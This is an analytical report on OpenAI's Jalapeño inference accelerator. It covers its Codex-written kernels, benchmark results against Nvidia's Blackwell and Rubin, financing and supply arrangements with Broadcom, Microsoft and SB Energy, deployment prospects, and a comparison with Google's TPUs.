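The kernels are written in Gluon, a language OpenAI built on top of Triton, its earlier language for programming GPUs. Gluon gives the programmer more direct control of the hardware than Triton does. A Gluon program specifies a layout, which maps each element of a matrix to the place in the hardware that holds it. OpenAI also developed a form of algebra for these layouts, so software can convert one layout into another and prove that every element ends up in the right place.

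The process starts with a kernel that gives correct answers but runs slowly. An AI system then tries other ways of placing the data, dividing up the work and scheduling the steps. Automated checks catch versions that produce wrong results. OpenAI can test performance in a simulator called chilisim before using an actual chip, and the simulator's speed estimates are within 5 percent of the real hardware's speed. People were closely involved in the early kernels, but by August Codex was doing much more of the work by itself.

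OpenAI says AI-written versions of selected parts of gpt-oss-120b ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by its human experts. The gain for the whole model would be smaller. If those parts took up half of the running time, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the whole model about 1.3 times as fast.

Codex's speed at supporting unfamiliar models is probably more important. OpenAI's original plan for the chip did not include any of the three open-weight models in the August tests, but the team got all three running fast within two months. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses an unusual way of compressing the KV cache, and OpenAI had no kernels for it before preparing for the benchmark. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. OpenAI also showed them the video game *Doom* running on the chip. Codex had ported the game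 from prompts alone.

The hardware design relies on this ability. On most accelerators, software moves data into a small local memory at set times. Jalapeño's cores instead use caches and can run later instructions while earlier ones wait for data. This avoids some fixed delays, but the chip has to fetch data before the core needs it, and the timing is hard to predict. OpenAI calls the chip a clear and predictable target for programmers, which is a fair description of where data is stored but less so of when it arrives. TechInsights (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño: The Architectural Decisions Behind Its Inference Efficiency*, says OpenAI uses Codex to find a good fetching pattern for each matrix size.

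TechInsights still considers the software's maturity a weak point, whereas Shan and colleagues call the software "already proven". The August tests are strong evidence that Codex can write fast kernels for a new chip, but they provide much less evidence about the rest of the serving software, which has to route requests, manage caches and recover from failures while millions of people use it.

### The August results

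OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how quickly and efficiently a system serves a model. The tests used gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Prompts were nominally 8,000 tokens long and answers 1,000. The comparison chips were Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, from its Blackwell generation. OpenAI calculated throughput per kilowatt from the published power rating of each chip package, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño.

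*OpenAI's InferenceX results, with Jalapeño's figure first in each pair*

| Model | Comparison chip and power rating | Peak tokens per second per kW | End-to-end latency | Top speed for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GB200, 1,200 W | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s | 1,459 vs 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300, 1,400 W | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s | 700 vs 169 |
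| Kimi K2.5 | GB300, 1,400 W | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s | 694 vs 182 |

The throughput figures are for "mixed" tokens, which appears to mean that OpenAI counted prompt and answer tokens together. If so, about eight of every nine were prompt tokens, which take far less time to process than answer tokens.

Peak throughput and low latency also come from different settings. At 700 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 1.43 seconds, so the 1.65-second latency for DeepSeek R1 must come from a system with very few users. Peak throughput requires serving many users at once, which makes each of them wait longer.

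OpenAI's most dramatic comparison is at the GB300's fastest setting for a single user, 169 tokens per second. The GB300 serves hardly anyone else at that speed, so it delivers only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1, while Jalapeño delivers 12,258, or 104 times as many. Few operators would run a GB300 that way, so the ratio is a poor guide to typical costs. Jalapeño's more informative result is that it kept 62 percent of its peak throughput at a speed the GB300 could barely reach, so OpenAI could offer fast answers without giving up most of the chip's capacity.

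The choice of kilowatts as the unit also matters. Multiplying throughput per kilowatt by the power rating gives the throughput of each package.

*Worked example: peak throughput on DeepSeek R1, per kilowatt and per package*

| Quantity | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per kW | 19,641 | 11,781 |
| Power rating of one package | 0.7 kW | 1.4 kW |
| Tokens per second per package | about 13,750 | about 16,490 |
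| Packages needed for 1 million tokens per second | 73 | 61 |
| Combined rating of those packages | 51 kW | 85 kW |

For the same output, OpenAI would need 20 percent more packages but 40 percent less rated power. Jalapeño also produces less per package on Kimi K2.5, though slightly more than the GB200 on gpt-oss-120b. Each GB300 package has two large compute dies and Jalapeño's has one, so lower output per package doesn't indicate a weak design. Throughput per kilowatt is the right measure for a company short of electricity, but the number of packages would matter more if memory or packaging were scarcer than power.

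### How much the tests can support

OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab, so the results are very unlikely to be made up, but they did not run the full set of benchmarks themselves. They also confirmed that the models score about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. This check would reveal a serious calculation error, but it might miss a small loss of quality on harder work because GSM8K is easy for current models.

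Power ratings are only a rough guide to electricity use. OpenAI measured Jalapeño at 550 watts or less during the tests, so the chip's real efficiency was better than the table suggests. OpenAI did not report the same measurement for Nvidia's chips, which may also have drawn less than their ratings. The ratings also exclude the power used by the rest of the system and its cooling.

Neither side in the table used speculative decoding, although operators commonly use it. In this technique, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. When OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 with a version called multi-token prediction on the GB300 but kept Jalapeño at one token per pass, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt fell from 1.7 to about 1.5 times. Its lead in latency fell from 3.6 to 2.2 times, according to ServeTheHome.

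OpenAI expects multi-token prediction to improve Jalapeño's latency by another three to five times at the same efficiency. The GB300 gained much less in OpenAI's own comparison, where the change in the ratios implies that its latency improved by about 1.6 times and its peak throughput by about 1.1 times. Jalapeño might benefit more because it keeps the draft model and the large model on the same chips, but OpenAI has not yet published a measurement.

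The most important gap is that OpenAI designed Jalapeño especially for interactive agents, but each request in the August tests was a single prompt followed by a single answer. An agent calls the model repeatedly, adding to a long shared history each time. The system has to keep the KV cache from earlier steps quickly accessible, and when memory fills up, it has to move some caches elsewhere and bring them back later.

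SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called AgentX to test this, starting from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Systems that do well on short requests may do worse on AgentX. Nvidia and AMD have already published AgentX results for newer and larger models, but Jalapeño appears to have no public result as of early December 2026. Keeping caches close to the cores could help in such a test, but it could also make it harder to move work to idle chips.

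### Jalapeño against Rubin

Jalapeño will reach data centres alongside Nvidia's Rubin, which also uses HBM4, so beating the older Blackwell is a low bar. In figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, a Rubin system delivers 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as a Blackwell GB200 system. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell is smaller, at 1.5 to 1.9 times, but the two ratios come from different tests, so dividing one by the other would be misleading.

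Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with Rubin on a different basis from OpenAI's. They counted only output tokens and divided by all the power a site draws from the utility, including cooling and other overheads. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction, and the cost per token was almost the same.

The Rubin figures came from engineering samples, and Nvidia had not let SemiAnalysis test the chip. Shan and colleagues chose early results for both chips so that their software would be at a similar stage. That is a reasonable way to compare the two designs, but a buyer will care more about how they perform in 2027, when OpenAI expects to make most of its first Jalapeño chips.

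Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin have similar hardware specifications. One Rubin compute die can do 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about 30 percent more than Jalapeño's, and uses between 900 and 1,150 watts. At 900 watts, it does almost the same amount of arithmetic per watt as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's lead mainly to its software, which has progressed faster even though Rubin taped out a month earlier. They do not consider Nvidia's hardware inferior.

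A lead in software can shrink quickly, and Nvidia has many engineers working on Rubin. OpenAI also has improvements coming, including the B0 silicon and speculative decoding. The August comparison shows that a new team's first chip can compete with Nvidia's latest, but it is too early to say which will be more efficient in regular use.

### What the results imply for co-design

Part of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell comes from newer components, though OpenAI presents the results as evidence of a "full-stack advantage". Jalapeño has 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 8 for each Blackwell GPU in a GB300 system. Per kilowatt of rated power, Jalapeño has nearly four times as much bandwidth. Any competent design with HBM4 memory should beat Blackwell on work limited by memory bandwidth.

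Newer memory can't explain the whole speedup, though, because Jalapeño has less than twice the bandwidth per package but was about four times as fast for a single user on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. The rest must come from shorter delays, spreading the model over more chips, or both. OpenAI designed the cores, memory and network to make both possible.

This supports one kind of co-design, in which a company plans the chip together with the software that runs on it. OpenAI could leave out the shared cache and rely on difficult prefetching because it expected Codex to find good kernels. This design would be riskier for a merchant chipmaker, since many of its customers write their own kernels and might never get the chip's full performance.

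There is much less evidence for designing models and chips together. None of the three tested models was designed with Jalapeño in mind, and two came from other companies. Their strong results suggest that a general knowledge of language-model inference was enough to design the chip. OpenAI can therefore change its models without making the hardware obsolete, but the results also weaken the argument that a chip designer needs private knowledge of a particular company's models.

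OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead was even larger on its own frontier models, but it has given no figures. It says this is because the design helps more as models grow, which could be equally true of a large model from another company. A fairer test would run an OpenAI model and an outside model of similar size on both Jalapeño and Rubin, with the same decoding settings. A clearly larger lead for Jalapeño on the OpenAI model would be evidence that designing the chip and model together had helped.

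## Which parts of the stack OpenAI controls and which it buys

OpenAI planned Jalapeño's cores, memory and network together but manufactures none of them. Other companies supply nearly all the system's hardware, buildings and electricity. The control OpenAI gains from the chip therefore depends on its agreements with those companies, and in December 2026 it was still negotiating some of the largest deals.

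### Who does what

*Who designs, makes and runs each layer of a Jalapeño system*

| Layer | Design | Manufacture or construction | Ownership and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | OpenAI | None needed | OpenAI |
| Kernels and serving software | OpenAI | None needed | OpenAI |
| Accelerator | OpenAI (architecture), Broadcom (implementation) | TSMC | OpenAI or a partner such as Microsoft |
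| High-bandwidth memory | Probably Samsung | Probably Samsung | Same as the accelerator |
| Network switch chips | Broadcom | A foundry working for Broadcom | Same as the accelerator |
| Boards and racks | OpenAI with Celestica | Celestica | Same as the accelerator |
| Host processors | AMD | TSMC | Same as the accelerator |
| Data centres and power | Mostly cloud companies and developers | Their contractors and utilities | Microsoft, SB Energy and others, with OpenAI as customer or tenant |

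OpenAI has the most control over the software. It writes the kernels and the serving engine, known internally as Teacup, and can change either without asking a supplier.

OpenAI has less control over the chip, because it depends on Broadcom and TSMC. TSMC uses one 3-nanometre process for the main computing die and another for a smaller die that connects the chip to the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues think the memory comes from Samsung. Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers, and that its chief executive, Hock Tan, has warned that the current memory shortage can delay customers' use of Broadcom's chips.

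Each rack of 128 accelerators also contains about ten of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips. Six connect the accelerators within the rack, and Shan and colleagues think another four link the rack to others. The companion rack holds 32 AMD server processors, two in each of its 16 trays, so AMD earns money from every Jalapeño system even though it sells GPUs that compete with Jalapeño.

OpenAI gets data-centre space mainly by renting computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, which own and run the servers, or by leasing buildings, which gives it more say over which machines go inside. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026)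 had described the planned lease as OpenAI's first step towards controlling its infrastructure instead of renting it.

OpenAI is still a tenant at the southern Ohio campus, which will cost more than $500 billion and whose first phase is due by 2028. The project also relies on other companies' credit. *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion of credit support for the lease and owns a stake in SB Energy. The Straits Times reported that the arrangement would also secure long-term demand for Nvidia's chips, so the Ohio campus should not be confused with the 10 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom.

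OpenAI has also begun to influence data centre design. Friar cites Project Camellia in Georgia, where she says OpenAI can plan the facility around its customers' workloads. She also says the project will cover its own infrastructure and energy costs, recirculate its cooling water and undergo an independent public audit every year.

### The 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom

When OpenAI (2025) announced the agreement in October 2025, the companies already had "long-standing agreements" to develop and supply the accelerators. The agreement on the racks that would hold them was much less firm, because the companies had signed only a term sheet, a summary of the main terms that usually comes before a binding contract.

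The announcement set targets for Broadcom to start deploying racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. It gave no price, minimum order or penalty for missing the dates. Broadcom (2025) published the same text for its investors with a standard legal warning that the timing and benefits of the racks might differ from its expectations. OpenAI had a firm arrangement to develop the chip, but the 10 gigawatts was a goal, and neither company had disclosed a binding order for that amount.

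OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD included investment or stock, but OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the Broadcom deal included neither. A spokesperson declined to say how OpenAI would finance the Broadcom chips. Fortune estimated that the chips for one gigawatt of capacity cost roughly $35 billion at the time, or $350 billion for all 10 gigawatts.

By spring 2026, financing had become a serious problem. Gardizy reported in The Information's *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* that OpenAI and Broadcom had not settled how to fund the first phase. According to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*, Broadcom would finance it only if Microsoft committed to buying about 40 percent of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its own data centres and rent them to OpenAI.

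Broadcom wanted Microsoft's commitment because Microsoft is one of the world's most creditworthy companies. Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag* reports that, according to a person involved in the talks, Microsoft's purchase would give Broadcom confidence that it would get its money back. Sachin Katti, a manager at OpenAI, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message, but said it would apply only to the first chip. Microsoft had not yet agreed, and a refusal would have changed the financing terms.

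The first phase would use 1.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips Hits*. At $18 billion, that is about $14 billion per gigawatt, less than half Fortune's $35 billion. But the two figures may not cover the same equipment, because the $18 billion was for chip production and may exclude memory or other parts of the system. When Broadcom arranged financing for a one-gigawatt deployment by Anthropic, the first instalment alone was $35 billion.

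That financing came from a partnership with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Broadcom's finance chief said in September that the partnership would support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. This could give OpenAI a way to pay for chips without relying on Microsoft's credit, although the only instalment she described was for Anthropic. In June, OpenAI had named Microsoft as a data-centre partner for Jalapeño but had not said whether Microsoft would buy any chips.

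### Microsoft's rights to the designs

Microsoft may be able to use OpenAI's chip designs whether or not it buys the chips. OpenAI (2025) published its terms with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, two weeks after the Broadcom announcement. Under these terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods end in 2030, or sooner if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence. The research category excludes "any IP related to data center hardware and software", and Microsoft keeps its rights to that material.

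Microsoft's rights exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware, which would include the devices OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive. Jalapeño is data-centre hardware, so Microsoft's rights cover it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, read the terms the same way. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, he answered, "All of it," and agreed that consumer hardware was the only exception. Nadella said Microsoft had given OpenAI some of its own intellectual property to get started, because the two companies had built supercomputers together. He said Microsoft would first build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI, and "then we'll extend it".

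An amendment in April 2026 made it less clear whether Microsoft's licence covers Jalapeño. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention data-centre hardware. A chip that OpenAI uses only in its own service is not obviously a model or a product, so a narrow reading would exclude Jalapeño.

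Microsoft probably kept its hardware rights, because the announcement doesn't include their loss among the changes it lists. It also says the companies are collaborating on "next-generation silicon". But OpenAI published only summaries of both agreements, and the full contracts might confirm or contradict this reading.

Even with full rights to OpenAI's designs, Microsoft would still need a design partner to implement the architecture, a foundry to make the chip and a supply of memory. OpenAI also can't license Broadcom's technology. Microsoft would save most on the early work of deciding what to build, and it could adapt the design for its own models. OpenAI might then have a rival with a similar chip, lower borrowing costs and its own data centres.

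Under the October terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider, so OpenAI can put Jalapeño chips in other companies' data centers without offering Microsoft the business first.

### Deployment as of December 2026

OpenAI promised in June to make the first deployment by the end of 2026. Tan said in early September that Broadcom had started shipping Jalapeño, but a shipped chip may spend months in testing before it does useful work. A week before Tan's statement, OpenAI had only engineering samples. Shan and colleagues expected the first "production token" soon, and said OpenAI would collect reliability data with data-centre partners through January.

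As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it is using any Jalapeño chips to handle customers' requests. It could still keep its promise by putting a few racks into service before the end of the month, but that would add almost nothing to its total computing capacity.

OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. Shan and colleagues say production will increase gradually during 2027, with most chips arriving near the end of the year. Friar wrote that future generations were "already underway" but gave no dates for the second and third.

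On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI might install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre leased from the developer SB Energy. News agencies, including Reuters in *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026), repeated the report the next day. Faisal says that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that the talks concern a 1.2-gigawatt site near Austin, Texas, with one building of about 300 megawatts and another of about 450.

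SB Energy is trying to borrow billions of dollars to build the data centre. It and its lenders have discussed interest rates in the high teens but have not agreed on one, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026). At 18 percent, each billion dollars of debt would cost $180 million a year in interest. SB Energy would carry the debt and OpenAI would pay rent, according to Sina's *OpenAI拟在软银系数据中心部署300兆瓦自研芯片，加速摆脱英伟达依赖！* (2026). OpenAI would not have to borrow the money itself, but its rent would probably pay for much of the interest, because SB Energy would need enough rent to cover it.

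Faisal adds that Broadcom had considered supporting the project with its own credit, though its current role is unclear. SB Energy filed for a stock-market listing in September but has since put it on hold. OpenAI is also discussing other sites for the chips.

### How many chips that would be

Each 128-chip Jalapeño system needs 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Dividing a site's power by 1.25 kilowatts gives the number of chips it could run if none of the electricity went to cooling. The last column of the table accounts for cooling and other overheads using Epoch AI's range of 20 to 50 percent.

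*Worked example: Jalapeño chips for a given amount of power*

| Power | 128-chip systems, before cooling | Chips, before cooling | Chips, after cooling and other overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW (OpenAI's next goal) | 625 | 80,000 | 53,000 to 67,000 |
| 300 MW (SB Energy talks) | 1,875 | 240,000 | 160,000 to 200,000 |
| 1.3 GW (reported first phase) | 8,125 | 1.04 million | 690,000 to 870,000 |
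| 10 GW (target for the end of 2029) | 62,500 | 8 million | 5.3 to 6.7 million |

OpenAI has not said whether its 10 gigawatts includes cooling. The bottom row is also only a guide, because later generations will make up much of the total and may draw more or less power per chip. If the reported $18 billion pays for the whole first phase, each chip costs between $17,000 and $26,000.

The SB Energy site would be a large deployment for a company's first chip, but it would provide only 3 percent of the 10 gigawatts. If OpenAI had the entire 1.3-gigawatt first phase running by the end of 2027, which would be fast given that most of that year's chips will arrive late, it would still need to add 8.7 gigawatts in the next 24 months. That is about 360 megawatts a month, more than the capacity of one building of the size under discussion in Texas.

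Delays in building data centres and the memory shortage, rather than chip production, may hold up deployment. Tan mentioned both in September, when he told analysts that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" than it was forecasting but that he had to consider whether customers could put the chips to use in time. OpenAI controls neither problem, so the end of 2029 looks optimistic for the full 10 gigawatts.

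### Keeping the chip in-house

Richard Ho said in August that OpenAI needed too many Jalapeño chips to imagine selling them. By late September, the company had left open the possibility of selling them, but it still planned to use them internally and expected to have its "hands full" with the chip for "a good long time", according to Roach (2026), *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*.

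Keeping Jalapeño for its own use makes sense while OpenAI is short of computing capacity. Outside buyers would also expect documentation, technical support and software that worked without help from OpenAI's engineers. The chip's design would not prevent a sale, since Jalapeño has run other developers' models well.

Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company building its own accelerator should have its own model, because otherwise it must find or subsidise demand for the chip. OpenAI has plenty of demand from ChatGPT and Codex, but if that demand fell short of its forecasts, OpenAI would have no other customers for the surplus chips.

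Keeping the chip in-house probably makes it harder to finance too. If OpenAI couldn't pay for a building full of Nvidia GPUs, a lender could rent them to someone else. Jalapeño chips would be worth much less without OpenAI's software and the engineers who know how to run them. That may be one reason Broadcom wanted a purchase commitment from Microsoft, which has its own data centres and appears to have rights to the design. Microsoft could also become the first company to offer the technology to outside customers, if Nadella's plan to "extend" OpenAI's systems includes Jalapeño.

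### Which kinds of control OpenAI has gained

OpenAI's clearest gain is in design, because it can now decide what its next chip should do. Its reliance on Broadcom still limits that freedom, because a new design partner would have to redo much of the physical design, which would delay OpenAI. OpenAI may also have to share the results of its design work with Microsoft.

OpenAI has gained much less control over supply. It can order a chip that no other company can buy, and Shan and colleagues describe Broadcom's profit margin as lower than Nvidia's, though still high. But like other advanced accelerators, Jalapeño needs TSMC's production capacity and high-bandwidth memory, both of which are scarce. A disruption at TSMC would affect both Jalapeño and Nvidia's GPUs.

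In day-to-day operation, OpenAI's software assigns requests to chips, while the site operator usually manages power, cooling and the building. Who controls the hardware also depends on the contract. If Microsoft bought chips and rented them back to OpenAI, Microsoft would help decide when to repair, move or replace them. A direct lease from a developer could leave those decisions to OpenAI, so the Texas talks matter for control as well as size.

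OpenAI has gained least in ownership. It owns the architecture and the software, but other companies own most of the buildings and perhaps many of the first chips. This is a reasonable choice for a company that is losing money, since buying everything would require far more capital. But it also lets lenders and landlords slow the programme even if the chip works well. Broadcom hesitated over the first phase because it was unsure it would be repaid, a concern that a faster chip would not have resolved.

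## Google's TPUs

Google started using its first in-house accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 2015, nine years before OpenAI began designing Jalapeño. Google already had data centres, profits and a service that needed the chips, so it didn't have to rent space or find a creditworthy buyer for the first batch.

### Three minutes of voice search a day

Google's engineers began discussing special hardware in 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017). They kept deciding against it because few programs needed it, and Google's data centres had enough spare capacity to run those programs at almost no extra cost. In 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks on ordinary processors.

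Google started an urgent project to build its first TPU, a chip for inference, and bought GPUs for training. The goal was to get ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money. The team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, while OpenAI took about 16 months to get from its first hires to tape-out. But the first TPU was far simpler than Jalapeño. It used ordinary memory instead of HBM, plugged into existing servers and drew about 40 watts when busy. Richard Ho, who now runs OpenAI's hardware programme, co-wrote Google's 2017 paper on the chip, "In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit".

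Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres, using six programs that represented 95 percent of Google's neural-network inference. On an average weighted by how much Google used each program, a TPU die was about 15 times as fast as a K80 die and 29 times as fast as the Intel chip.

Limits on response time explain part of the gap. The developers of one program needed 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 had to work in small batches and reached only 37 percent of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80 percent of its own.

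Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so the paper uses performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. The TPU delivered 14 to 16 times the K80's performance per watt when the whole server was counted, and 25 to 29 times when the host processor was left out. Google had used the second, more flattering measure to justify the project. OpenAI's August results for Jalapeño also left out the host processor.

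The first TPU's one serious weakness was its slow memory. To stay fully busy, the chip needed to perform about 1,350 operations for each byte of weights it fetched, but four of the six programs performed only 64 to 200. On average, it spent 43 percent of its cycles waiting for weights. The engineers estimated that the faster type of memory used in the K80 would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. Language models have the same problem during decode, and current TPUs use HBM.

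### Grids, compilers and pods

The first TPU's systolic array had 256 rows and 256 columns of multipliers, or 65,536 in total. As in Jalapeño's array, each cell holds a weight while the inputs move past, one cell to the right at each step. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the result to a running total from the cell above and passes the new total down. Finished sums come out at the bottom. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic.

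A larger array can be slower. For a 600-by-600 matrix in one of Google's programs, a 256-wide array processes nine pieces in 18 microseconds. A 512-wide array needs only four pieces, but much of the array holds nothing useful and each piece takes four times as long, so the total rises to 32 microseconds. Google later used 128-wide arrays in chips such as 2021's TPU v4, then returned to 256 in 2024, according to Google's *tpu history report*. OpenAI gave Jalapeño support for smaller pieces to avoid the waste that comes with large arrays.

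Software controls most data movement on a TPU. The first TPU had no caches, could not reorder its instructions and did not predict which data it would need next. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, determined what to keep in the 24-megabyte main buffer and when to fetch weights. Because the chip behaved the same way every time, its response times were easy to predict.

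This simplicity made the software harder to write. Programs filled the whole buffer for the first 18 months, until Google developed a better way to allocate it. The largest of the six programs then needed only 14 megabytes. Google's compiler can plan when data will arrive. OpenAI's cores are less predictable, so the company relies on Codex to find good timings.

Google connects many chips into a pod to train or serve large models. In its largest pods, each chip has had direct links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite sides are joined. The TPU v4 pod had 4,096 chips, and the v5p pod of 2023 had 8,960.

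Optical circuit switches connect blocks of chips within these pods. Small mirrors in each switch steer light from one fibre to another, so software can change which blocks are directly connected without anyone moving a cable. The Broadcom switches in a Jalapeño rack instead route each packet of data by its address. An optical switch can't do that, but a training run that repeats the same communication pattern for weeks doesn't need it. If a chip fails, Google can route around its block and continue training.

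### Two chips for the eighth generation

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, handled both training and inference. In April 2026, Google announced separate chips for the eighth generation, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Each can also do the other's job, but less efficiently. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had foreseen the growth in inference several years earlier and decided that agents made specialised chips worthwhile.

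*Google's eighth-generation TPUs and Jalapeño*

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training | Inference | Inference only |
| HBM per chip | About 210 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Largest pod or single network | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips | 2,048 chips |
| Host processor | Google's Axion | Google's Axion | AMD |

A full pod of TPU 8t chips can perform 121 quintillion operations per second, or 12.6 quadrillion per chip. That is close to Jalapeño's 13.4 quadrillion if Google, like OpenAI, is counting 4-bit operations. The pod makes the 8t suited to training. Google aims for its chips to spend more than 97 percent of their time on useful work, and on a 100-day run each percentage point equals one day. Google's networking and software can link up to a million chips in one cluster.

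The TPU 8i uses a different network, called Boardfly, because delays matter more in inference. Four directly connected chips form a board, eight boards form a group and 36 groups form a pod. Every board links directly to every other board in its group, and every group links directly to every other group. A message crosses at most seven links, including three in the sender's group, one between groups and three in the receiver's group. It could cross up to 16 links in a torus of 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16.

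Like Jalapeño, the 8i has dedicated hardware for combining partial results from different parts of the chip, which Google says cuts the delay by up to a factor of five.

Vahdat also says that the 8i's 384 megabytes of fast on-chip memory can hold a model's entire "active working set", but that can only be true of some workloads. The 1,152 chips in a pod have about 442 gigabytes of this memory in total, which is less than the KV caches of the 32 Llama 3 405B users in Davies and colleagues' example. Models with smaller caches would fit more easily, but the 8i will still depend on its HBM for heavy use.

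Google says the 8i delivers 80 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood, its previous generation, and that both new chips deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. Google compares the chips only with Ironwood, so we can't use these figures to rank them against Jalapeño or Nvidia's Rubin.

In April, Google said both chips would be generally available by the end of 2026. NAND Research put general availability in late 2027, but Google Cloud was already promoting the pair to customers in October. On 9 November, Google added two more systems. The TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package for very long texts, and the TPU 8tx protects confidential data while the chip processes it. Rijo (2026), in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*, reports that Google has given no prices or launch dates for either.

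### What Google does for itself

Alphabet, Google's parent, described a "full-stack approach" in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), eight months before OpenAI launched Jalapeño. The phrase fits Google better because Google both trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs it designs, while OpenAI still has to buy or rent accelerators for every model it trains.

Training on its own chips also gives Google more opportunity to design models and hardware together. Vahdat says engineers at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, helped design the eighth generation, and that Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models. These details are more specific than anything OpenAI has published about designing Jalapeño around its own models. But Google has not reported how much slower Gemini would be on a chip designed without DeepMind's help, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

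Google also designs the host processor, the cooling system and many of the data centres that house its TPUs. Google says its data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years ago. Some of that gain comes from newer chips, but a company that plans the building and the chip together can also save power in cooling and distribution. OpenAI has only begun to influence the design of the buildings it leases.

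Google's other businesses make it much easier to pay for all this. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives an operating profit of $40.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice OpenAI's operating loss for all of 2025, according to leaked accounts. Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion of that profit. Most of the rest came from services such as Search, whose advertising sales don't depend on the success of a new TPU.

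Google can also use its cloud business to rent spare chips to other companies if Gemini needs less computing than expected. OpenAI has no similar way to use spare Jalapeño chips.

### What Google still buys

Google still hires design partners after eight generations of TPUs. On 6 April 2026, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google. Under the first, a long-term agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply custom TPUs for future generations. The second, a supply agreement, covers networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". Broadcom's filing gives that date only for the components, though news reports often apply it to both agreements. The companies did not disclose financial terms, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026).

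Google has more than one TPU partner. NAND Research says Broadcom handles the TPU 8t, the Taiwanese company MediaTek handles the 8i, and TSMC makes both. If Broadcom raised its prices, Google could give MediaTek a larger share of the next generation. OpenAI has used only Broadcom so far.

Google can also choose another company's part over its own. When Google launched the 8t and 8i, Vahdat argued that owning both the Axion host and the accelerator allowed efficiencies that separate designs could not match. Seven months later, Google chose AMD's EPYC processors as hosts for the 8tx, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

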